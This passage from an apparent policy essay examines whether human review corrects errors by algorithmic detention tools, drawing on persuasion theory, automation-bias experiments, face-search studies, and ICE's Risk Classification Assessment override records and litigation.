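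The result holds whenever something selects evidence in favour of one outcome, even if the software itself has no goal like the prosecutor's. A minister may set a target for removals. Managers may keep the version of the program that leads to fewer escapes, because an escape makes the news and an unnecessary detention usually doesn't. A developer may connect the breach records first because somebody asked for them. These choices can produce a one-sided file even if nobody intends one. They are unlikely to match the prosecutor's ideal design, though, so the 60 per cent is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Where nothing favours either outcome, omissions are ordinary errors, and some of them will help the detainee.

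An authority that favours detention does not always need to design the evidence. In the model, the prosecutor gains from evidence only because the judge would otherwise acquit. If the law or the officer's habits already make detention the default, the authority can get the same result with an empty file. The tagging reviews came close to this, since Parliament had made monitoring the default for people facing deportation.

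The model's last condition is that the judge has no other source of information. When she convicts, she is exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more information would help her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note. If the officer telephones each of the 60 men and the calls clear 10 of the 30 who would not abscond, the number of correct decisions in 100 rises from 70 to 80.

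But an authority that expects these calls can redesign its file. If it flags 45 harmless men instead of 30, the calls clear 15 of them, and the officer again detains 60 men, half of them wrongly. The authority would run out of people to flag only if the calls cleared more than four in seven of the harmless men. A second source therefore gives more protection if the file's designers can't adjust the file in response, or if the source is very good.

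### A reviewer who assumes the worst

Before Kamenica and Gentzkow, two economists gave a reason to worry less about one-sided evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If he says the box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she assumes the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to disclose the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, provided the buyer can detect when he withholds one.

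An officer could apply this to her file. If the file has no record of a search for the man's letters, she would assume he sent a good explanation and release him. An authority that wants to detain people would then have to search the inbox and show her the result.

The officer's scepticism works only if she can tell withheld information from information that never existed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, but buyers can't treat his silence as proof of a bad product because the test may have been inconclusive. Similarly, an empty field in a detention file may mean that the system withheld something or that there was nothing to record. If the officer always assumed that a letter had been withheld, she would release many people who had never sent one.

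How much evidence the officer can take in also affects which errors she can detect. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, say five items out of fifty, so the salesman reports the five most favourable. Similarly, if the designers of a five-line summary favour detention, the officer gets the five facts that look worst for the man. She can infer that whatever they left out is less damaging than the mildest of the five, but not whether it would clear him.

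Scepticism can make an authority disclose only information it already has. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor already reports all his results, and scepticism wouldn't make him run a better test. Similarly, an authority that never opened the inbox has no letter to disclose. In principle, the judge could insist on a better test by refusing to convict unless the evidence left no doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if she could bind herself to this in advance, the prosecutor might as well reveal everything. Without that commitment, she has no reason to prefer acquittal once she faces the 50 per cent case. A legislature can make the commitment for an officer, for instance by prohibiting detention unless the authority has searched particular records. It would have to accept that some people who would abscond will go free because the authority didn't do a required search.

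### A second party with its own evidence

Another reply is that courts don't rely on one side for the evidence. A defence lawyer has good reason to look for the letters that the authority ignored. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties may be unnecessary to bring out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' motives. When she isn't, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as may well be true of a detainee and an authority that wants to keep him locked up.

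*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), a later study of parties who design their own evidence, shows that competition can increase or reduce what the decision-maker learns, depending on which investigations each party can carry out. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to reveal more in a model where any party can investigate anything, including whatever its rivals are investigating.

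Competition between senders may still not produce full disclosure. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who each promote their own proposal to one decision-maker. They disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. This resembles firms bidding for a contract more than a detention hearing, where the two sides argue about one person. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) found that receivers learned more and earned more with two senders who revealed information in turn than with one, but did not get the full information that theory predicts with two.

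A detained man rarely has the powers that every party has in the more hopeful model. He can say that the missed appointments are not his, but he can't search the attendance database for the namesake who missed them. With a lawyer, access to the underlying records and enough time, he comes closer to being the competitor described in that model. A second program that drew on the same database wouldn't be a substitute, because it would count the same two appointments and give the officer a second report against him.

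## How people judge after a machine has judged first

Some of a system's errors leave a trace in the file, and a perfectly careful reviewer would catch all of those. Psychologists have tested for decades how many such errors people catch, usually by giving volunteers a machine's answer along with evidence that sometimes contradicts it. People often miss errors they could have seen. They also ignore good advice from the machine, and often the same people do both.

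### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with a computer monitoring it for them to people who flew without one. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

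The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

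An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and a *commission error* is following its wrong instruction. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
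|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The middle row is the difference between the other two.) The aid improved the students' overall performance, so an authority that measured only average accuracy would conclude that it worked. But in a detention system, the twelve events would be people the machine was wrong about, and most of them would have been better off with a reviewer who had no machine.

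The students relied too heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid was there to take over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such errors to attention. They conclude that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students had to keep steering, so they relied on the aid to monitor the gauges. A detention officer with thirty files and a ringing telephone is in much the same position. She may check the two missed appointments that the system flagged but never open an attached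 hospital letter that it didn't flag.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that those who felt personally accountable checked it more often. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. An officer who explains a detention weeks later may likewise sincerely remember a check she never made, because it is one she would normally make.

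### Predicting risk with a score on the page

Pilots can check an instruction against their cockpit gauges, but a risk score is harder to check because it concerns something that has not happened yet. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied how people use risk scores to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court.

Researchers trained a program on the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released, so they knew whether each had broken the terms of release. Then 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk that each would break those terms, in steps of ten percentage points. Some workers also saw the program's estimate. Each prediction earned a score of 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted risk and o is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if he didn't. A perfect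 prediction scores 1, and an answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.75.

Seeing the program's estimate made workers more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it. Workers averaged 0.756 without the estimate and 0.786 with it, while the program alone scored 0.807. The estimate also lowered their false alarm rate from 17.7 to 14.8 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for the program.

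To measure how strongly the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction of workers who did not see the score, t is the average prediction of those who did, and r is the score itself. If workers predict 30 per cent without the score, the score is 50 per cent, and workers who see it predict 42 per cent, the influence is 0.6. The measured average was 0.61, so workers gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement. The program was more accurate than they were, so they should have given it even more weight. But a reviewer who gave a wrong score as much weight as these workers did would make a serious mistake.

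A reviewer can do this only if she can tell good scores from bad ones. The workers' ratings of the program's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Workers who were more confident in themselves tended to predict less accurately.

The experiment tested how well people use information that the machine already has, and people are usually not very good at that. The profiles contained the five facts that the program used, plus the defendant's race and gender. The workers could not telephone the defendant or read a letter from his employer, so they had almost no independent evidence. The result therefore does not rule out that human reviewers with such evidence could add something.

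The program was not very accurate either. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, describes a second experiment using 300 defendants, of whom 32.3 per cent broke the terms of their release. The program scored 0.803 and the participants averaged 0.768. Someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant, without reading anything about them, would have scored about 0.78.

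Accuracy is also only part of what a court wants from a release decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many policy decisions balance reducing risk against other goals. If a score makes officials attend more to risk and less to those goals, their predictions may improve while their decisions get worse. An officer who sees "high risk" may give less weight to the fact that the detainee's daughter is in hospital, even though the score has nothing to do with her.

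### Following the machine selectively

The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When the program's estimate was lower than people would have given on their own, it influenced them about equally for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. People also raised the risk above the score in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants.

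Double counting seems to be part of the cause. Black defendants in the data had more prior convictions on average, and the program's estimate already included those. Participants saw the convictions in the profile and raised the estimate again. The program added about 7.5 percentage points to the average prediction for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That gap is small, and whether it was statistically significant depended on how Green and Chen tested it.

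Researchers call this behaviour *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Experiments on teacher evaluation tested it more directly. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in a later version with Dutch civil servants. That version took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more careful.

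The teacher experiments found no general automation bias, but this does not necessarily contradict the flight simulator study, because the comparisons were different. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a machine with people who had no advice, whereas the teacher experiments compared a machine with a human adviser. It is quite possible that advice in general makes people search less, and that a machine's advice does so no more than an expert's.

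Selective adherence is a particular problem for human review because the reviewer's discretion can disadvantage some of the people it should protect. Suppose a system wrongly rates two men as likely to abscond. If the officer questions and corrects the rating only for the man who reminds her of her brother, her review halves the errors but creates an inequality that the software did not have.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

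One easy remedy would be to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the defendant's guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last.

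One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first.

The advantage did not last. After judging, the first group had to look at the wrong answer and confirm or change it, and the share who were right fell to 43.2 per cent. In the other group, 34.2 per cent were right at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly on their own, at least 17 gave up the right answer within a minute or so of seeing the machine's.

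Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, but about 67 chose "medium", the one remaining option. This kind of compromise can do harm in detention, even if it may look healthy in a study of bias. The middle option in detention might be an ankle tag, so a machine's error could lead a reviewer to tag a man they would otherwise have released.

A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases, gave a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, while those who saw it first gave 28. This difference is more worrying because the evidence was deliberately clear this time.

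Judging first makes people less accurate when the machine is right. In the first experiment, 63.2 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged without it. Whether the change of order helps overall therefore depends on how often the machine errs and how much each kind of error matters. Green and Chen's second experiment, on pretrial release and loan applications, gives more support for judging first. They compared several ways of presenting a risk score, and people predicted best when they made their own estimate and then revised it after seeing the score.

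The witness statements in these experiments did not come from the AI, so participants who judged first were relying on independent evidence, which the detention officer doesn't have. If she writes down her own view after reading a summary that the system wrote, the system's assessment still comes before hers. To test the remedy properly, an authority would have to give her the underlying records and withhold both the summary and the rating.

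### Why a list of faces is harder than a pair

Reviewing the results of a face search is much harder than checking a passport, although it looks like the same task repeated a few times. A border officer compares a traveller with the photograph in his passport. In a face search, software compares one photograph with a database of perhaps millions and returns the people who look most like it, and the reviewer then decides whether any of them is the right person.

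Suppose that only one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the man in a photograph to fool a particular reviewer. She would almost never make a mistake on randomly chosen pairs of strangers. But a database of ten million people contains about 100 such lookalikes, and the software is designed to find them. If the wanted man isn't in the database, the software can return a list of twenty people who would all fool her. If he is, he is one of about 101 people who look right to her.

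Strong resemblance is normally good evidence that two photographs show the same person, but it is much weaker evidence after a facial recognition search, because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the suspect. A reviewer who finds that the two look alike is mostly confirming that the search worked. Treating the resemblance as separate proof of identity can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Evidence that the software did not use to rank candidates, such as proof that the candidate was in another city that day, is far more useful than a longer look at his face.

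*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of this kind, which the software had drawn from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made many more mistakes than people in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. A group of specialist facial examiners did considerably better than both, so higher accuracy is possible, but ordinary practice on the job doesn't seem to produce it. One likely reason is that an officer who accepts the wrong face rarely finds out.

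The reviewer may also know that a match has already been declared. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already decided whether the faces matched. The label shifted their ratings and changed how much similarity they required before they called two faces a match, but it did not make them worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

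To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer who sees no label accepts 90 of 100 true matches and 10 of 100 false ones. If a "match" label lowers the similarity she requires without changing how well she can tell true matches from false ones, she might accept 95 of the true matches and 19 of the false ones. That is five more true matches but nearly twice as many false ones, which does more harm than good on a list that consists mainly of lookalikes.

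Howard and colleagues found that the label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a human, much as in the teacher experiments. This matters for police forces that require a second examiner to confirm a match, because knowing the first examiner's decision can influence the second examiner in the same way.

### Warnings, training and explanations

Telling people to be careful often doesn't work. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students the flight task, alone or in pairs, after one of three briefings. Students told only that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

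Explaining the error worked better than ordering people to verify, but the best-trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of problems that students missed when the aid did not flag them. Adding the word "verify" to every instruction had no effect. Adding a second crew member had no effect either, which gives authorities reason to doubt that requiring a second signature will solve the problem.

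Warnings about AI have worked somewhat better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which non-experts worked on a simulated medical task with a biased AI, and a warning message reduced how much of the bias they took on. Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases made no apparent difference. The paper acknowledges that the participants, unlike doctors, may have had no reason to care about the distinction. A detention officer also has strong reasons to care, because an escape may end her career and an unnecessary detention probably won't. A warning that the system makes mistakes could even make her more cautious about release.

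Green and Chen's second experiment, which had 1,156 participants on the pretrial task and 732 on the loan task, tested whether explaining the score helped people use it. Participants who saw which facts had pushed the score up or down predicted better than people with no score, but they could not judge how accurate the program was or adjust their reliance on it to match. The racial bias in how people used the score also remained. When Green and Chen instead told participants after each prediction what the defendant had really done, those participants were no more accurate about defendants than people who had never seen the score.

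An explanation's usefulness depends on whether the reviewer can check it. An officer who reads "High risk because of two missed appointments" knows which fact to verify, and if she asks the detainee, she may discover that someone else with the same name missed them. If she has only the file, the explanation repeats the error in plainer language and may make her more confident in it.

### Systems that can argue

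In nearly all of these experiments the machine produced a number, a label or a short instruction, but a language model can also produce an argument for its conclusion. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

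The study did not test officials reviewing detention. A person deciding whether to give to charity has no file to examine and no legal duty to be impartial, and can walk away without consequences for anybody else. Software that drafts reasons for detention may also have no instruction to persuade, though readers could still find its prose convincing. Still, the preprint makes it harder to assume that an experienced official will see through a well-written case for the wrong outcome, because the systems beat debating champions, who are about as practised in argument as people get.

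### How far officers resemble the volunteers

People over-rely on machines in some experiments and under-rely on them in others. Agudo and colleagues describe a study in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and were told that the program was right 68 per cent of the time. Only a minority changed their answers. These participants had already committed to an answer and knew that the program was often wrong. Skitka's students also knew that their aid could be wrong, but they had not committed to an answer first, and they were steering at the same time.

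The findings on over-reliance and under-reliance therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they tend to describe different situations. People tend to over-rely on a machine's answer when they are busy, see the answer first and would have to look for the evidence against it. They under-rely more when they have already formed a view. Detention reviews usually resemble the first situation, since reviewers have heavy caseloads and see the recommendation at the top of the form. In both situations, people show little ability to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, which is the ability a reviewer needs most.

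Most of the volunteers were students or online workers who earned a few dollars and whose decisions could not harm anyone. Agudo and colleagues defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which they behaved like professionals, but Green and Chen say that more research is needed to establish whether judges behave the same way. The evidence on professionals is mixed. Pilots made the same errors as students, passport officers matched faces no better than students, and wrong suggestions from software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. But child-welfare workers in the United States appropriately overrode a risk tool in most of the cases where its score was wrong, apparently by drawing on other information.

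*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection staff saw an algorithm's risk score for some of the children reported to them but not for others. The researchers then tracked what happened to the children. Among children with low scores, the tool reduced racial disparities in harm, whereas Green and Chen's volunteers had used a score in a way that widened disparities. One possible reason is that the staff knew things about the families that an online worker could not have learned from a five-line profile. The result may not carry over to other settings, because child protection workers make their own enquiries as a normal part of the job.

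Laboratory experiments may also make review look easier than it is. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and Agudo's imaginary AI was wrong in a third of cases. A reviewer who sees an error once a month has less reason to stay alert than those volunteers did. More importantly, the volunteers in both experiments could check the machine against accurate gauges or witness statements, while the detention officer has no comparable evidence.

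## What override records show about detention and release

Agencies rarely run experiments on their own reviewers, but many count how often reviewers override the system. Unlike the laboratory studies, these counts cover real officials' decisions about real people. However, they are easy to misread because excellent and useless reviewers can have the same override rate.

### How to read an override rate

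If a system makes 10,000 determinations and reviewers override 300 of them, the override rate is 3 per cent. The reviewers may have caught every error if the system was wrong 300 times. But if it was wrong 1,000 times and they picked their 300 cases at random, only about 30 overrides would have been right, and about 970 errors would have been left uncorrected.

Telling these situations apart takes two more figures. The *share of overrides that were right* is the number of right overrides divided by all overrides. The *share of errors overridden* is the number of right overrides divided by all the system's errors. Call these p and c, and let o be the override rate and e the system's error rate. Then

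c = p × o ÷ e.

If reviewers override 3 per cent of a system's decisions and 10 per cent of its decisions are wrong, they correct at most 30 per cent of the errors.

| Errors in 10,000 determinations | Right overrides, out of 300 | Share of overrides that were right | Share of errors overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 300 | 9 | 3% | 3% | 582 |
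| 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 700 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10% | 3% | 1,240 |

Review made things worse in two of these rows, because a wrong override replaces a correct determination with an error. If there are only two possible outcomes and both kinds of error count equally, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

But the errors may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary detention is three times as bad as a mistaken release, an officer should release anyone whose detention has more than a one in four chance of being unnecessary. She could then be wrong in most of her overrides and still be doing her job well.

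An agency always knows its override rate, but it can only partly work out the other two figures, because it finds out whether someone would come to their hearings only if it releases them. The share of errors overridden is even harder to work out, because it depends on the errors that reviewers accepted. One partial check is how often a later decision-maker with separate evidence, such as a judge at a bond hearing, releases people the agency chose to detain.

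### A tool meant to reduce detention

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) has one of the longest public override records of any detention system. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, traces this reform to a 2009 ICE study that recommended risk assessment, when the Obama administration wanted to limit detention to people who needed it. ICE started using the tool in 2012 and extended it nationwide in January 2013.

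The fullest early figures are in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. An officer asked each new detainee up to 178 questions about convictions, family, health and immigration history, which added 15 to 30 minutes to the interview. The software then rated the person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing.

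The tool used these ratings to recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release under supervision. (A bond is money that a detainee pays to go free and loses if they do not appear.) In some difficult cases it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. The officer could override a recommendation but had to justify doing so in writing. At least two levels of staff reviewed each case.

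Between July 2012 and December 2013, officers overrode 49,861 of 228,095 decisions, or 21.9 per cent. That looks like healthy independence, but breaking the total down by recommendation gives a different impression. (The percentages in the last column follow from DHS OIG's counts.)

| The tool's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
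| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 2% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 72% |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 33% |
| None | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | n/a |

About 87 per cent of the overrides made the outcome stricter, mostly by denying bond to people for whom the tool had recommended it. When the tool recommended detention without bond, officers agreed 98 per cent of the time. A person wrongly recommended for detention therefore had little chance of relief from human review, even though the overall override rate made officers look independent.

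The figures do not show whether the officers or the tool was right. The officers may have known that many people with bond recommendations were likely to abscond, or they may have preferred detention. DHS OIG found that ICE did not check how often immigration judges offered bond to people it had refused to release, or how often people whom the tool recommended for release absconded. ICE therefore could not calculate what share of overrides were right or what share of the tool's errors officers overrode.

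ICE answered that the tool was meant to make decisions consistent, transparent and aligned with the agency's priorities, not to predict what judges would do, and that some overrides were desirable. By then it had also changed the scoring, and the override rate fell to 7.6 per cent between January and August 2014. DHS OIG was unconvinced, noting that ICE measured whether the recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make".

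An override rate can fall sharply without changing anyone's decision. Suppose the tool had recommended detention without bond in all 64,892 bond cases, and officers had decided every case exactly as they did. Overrides would have dropped from 49,861 to 24,837, which is 10.9 per cent of decisions.

### Bond and release disappear

ICE later stopped the tool from recommending bond, and then from recommending release. The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a court filing, uses ICE's own spreadsheets to analyse 20,433 decisions by its New York office. It dates the last bond recommendation to 13 February 2015 and the last release recommendation to 5 June 2017, apart from three entries in 2019 that Hausman regards as data errors. Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science and previously a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, prepared the analysis for people suing ICE.

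ICE gave a slightly different account in a statement published in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, saying the tool could no longer recommend release but could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. In New York, the tool made no bond recommendations in the 11,185 cases after February 2015. Other offices might have differed, though *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* also describes detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation left after 2017.

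New York's final decisions changed along with the tool, but the timing does not fit a simple story.

| Year | Decisions | Offered bond | Released | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 1,112 | 960 | 60% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 559 | 1,025 | 60% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 45 | 116 | 92% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 1 | 84 | 94% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 4 | 71 | 97% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 1 | 45 | 99% |
| 2019, to September | 1,647 | 1 | 35 | 98% |

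Yearly release totals can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of who was in custody. The plaintiffs and the court have compared the period before June 2017, when about 16 per cent of people were released, with the period after it, when under 2 per cent were. But nearly nine in ten of the earlier releases were in 2013 and 2014, and the steepest fall came in 2015, when the tool could still recommend release. The number of cases also halved that year, so the office was probably dealing with a different group of people.

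In 2016 the tool recommended release for 82 of the 113 people in New York whom it rated low-risk on both flight and danger, and the office released 47 of them. In 2018 it recommended release for none of the 163 people with that rating. For 144 of them it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor, which is, on paper, a fully human decision. The office released five of the 163 and detained the other 158, including at least 139 of the 144 left to a supervisor.

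None of those 139 detentions would count as a failure to override, because there was no recommendation to depart from. The New York supervisors could see that the tool had rated these people low-risk and detained nearly everyone anyway, so they were not misled by a false risk rating. The detention officer with the namesake's file, by contrast, lacked the fact that would have changed her decision.

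Evans and Koulish (2020) offer an explanation in *Manipulating Risk*. They were the first researchers to obtain and publish the tool's algorithm, and they argue that political preferences about enforcement drove its recommendations more than flight risk or danger did. If so, it is unclear what counts as a wrong recommendation, because a recommendation to detain a low-risk person could be wrong about the risk and still be what the agency wanted.

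### What happened when the software changed overnight

To find out whether the tool itself changed decisions, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the abruptness of the 2017 change. He compared decisions shortly before 5 June with decisions shortly after it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. In a simple version, the researcher fits one trend line to the release rate before the change and another after it, and measures the gap between them on the day itself:

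release rate = a + b × t + τ × D + g × t × D.

Here t is the number of days since the change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 after. The terms b and g let the release rate drift at different speeds before and after the change, and τ is the sudden jump in the rate when the change happens.

The method deals with the problem in the New York totals. If ICE had arrested more and more people with criminal records throughout 2017, release would have become gradually rarer, and the trend lines would have accounted for that. But the people ICE booked on 2 June and 8 June were probably much alike. Arrests could explain a sudden drop only if the kind of person in custody had changed abruptly when the software did.

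Hausman found that release, either on bond or outright, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent, so about 50 more people in every 1,000 decisions stayed in detention. The tool had started to recommend detention in more than nine cases in ten, and officers departed from that recommendation only slightly more often than before.

Supervisors then reversed part of that small increase. Hausman reports that when an officer disagreed with the tool and ordered release, a supervisor was more likely than before to overrule the officer. In this system, a second human review made it harder for officers to correct a recommendation to detain. A statistic based on final decisions would count the overruled cases as agreement with the tool, so a low override rate may hide officers' disagreement.

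When ICE removed the recommendation, it also changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman says he could not separate the effect of the scores from that of removing the recommendation. A brief by the New York Civil Liberties Union, NYCLU (2020), adds that ICE emailed its field offices about the changes on 6 June. Some officers may have been responding to what the email indicated about headquarters' wishes rather than to the change in the tool. The study is therefore strong evidence about the combined effect of the software changes and the announcement, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing the recommendation alone.

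It also doesn't show that the additional detentions were mistakes. Some of those 50 people in 1,000 might have absconded. But if the people on either side of the date were alike, officers released a group in early June that they would have detained a week later, with no new evidence about the risk. By any fixed standard, they were wrong about that group either before or after the change. A government may change its standard, but Hausman concludes that it should do so openly. Here, a policy change took effect through an update to risk-assessment software.

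### After the New York lawsuit

In 2020 detainees sued over what they called a "No-Release Policy". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE's main argument was that no such policy existed because officials exercised discretion in each case. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected this argument and in March 2020 ordered the New York office to return to its practice from before June 2017. The parties settled in 2022, but ICE did not concede in the settlement that it had ever had a no-release policy (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement*, 2022).

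The settlement required what advocates of human review usually ask for. Officers had to consider release for every person it covered, take special vulnerabilities into account, complete training and document their assessments, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case. Newsday reports that the office released 0.8 per cent of people and set bond for another 0.4 per cent between March 2022 and February 2025, and that Hellerstein found in 2025 that it had not measurably changed its practices.

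The plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the pattern outlasted the administration that removed the release recommendation, and the software cannot be the whole explanation. Staff who are used to detaining everyone can keep doing so while filling in forms about each person.

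### Whether ICE still uses the tool

ICE was still using the risk assessment in 2023, though unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report in which the inspector general found that officers had not run the assessment for 33 per cent of detainees that fiscal year. New York and Newark completed all of their assessments, and Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in areas with low completion, such as Houston, said each office could do things its own way. The ICE office that oversaw the process had disbanded in January 2017, five months before the release recommendation was removed, and nobody had taken over its work.

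In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5 per cent. The inspector general treated these overrides as a possible danger to the public and found that 190 in a sample of 266 lacked a sufficient written justification. That is a fair criticism of the record-keeping, but it doesn't show that the releases were wrong. To judge the releases, one would need to know how many of those people later absconded or committed crimes. Judging the reviewers would also require knowing how many of the other 327,724 people could have been released safely.

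Nearly all of those released, 11,608 people, had a high flight-risk rating. The Bronx Defenders' *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* alleges that the 2017 changes made the tool automatically rate many people high-risk, regardless of how long they had lived in the United States. If that is correct, the rating is weak evidence that releasing them was reckless.

In 2015 the inspector general called the tool ineffective for deciding whom to release. Nine years later, the inspector general criticised officers for not using the tool and for not explaining why they departed from its recommendations. Both criticisms can be justified, but an officer who read only the later one would conclude that it is safer to accept a recommendation to detain.

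The tool's importance since 2025 is less certain, because the Trump administration adopted a policy of mandatory detention for many of the people it wants to deport, including some who have lived in the country for years. If an officer has no power to release someone, the tool's recommendation cannot affect the decision. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy on 28 April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). Where that ruling applies, individual decisions matter again, and the RCA may too.

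### Judges and probation officers

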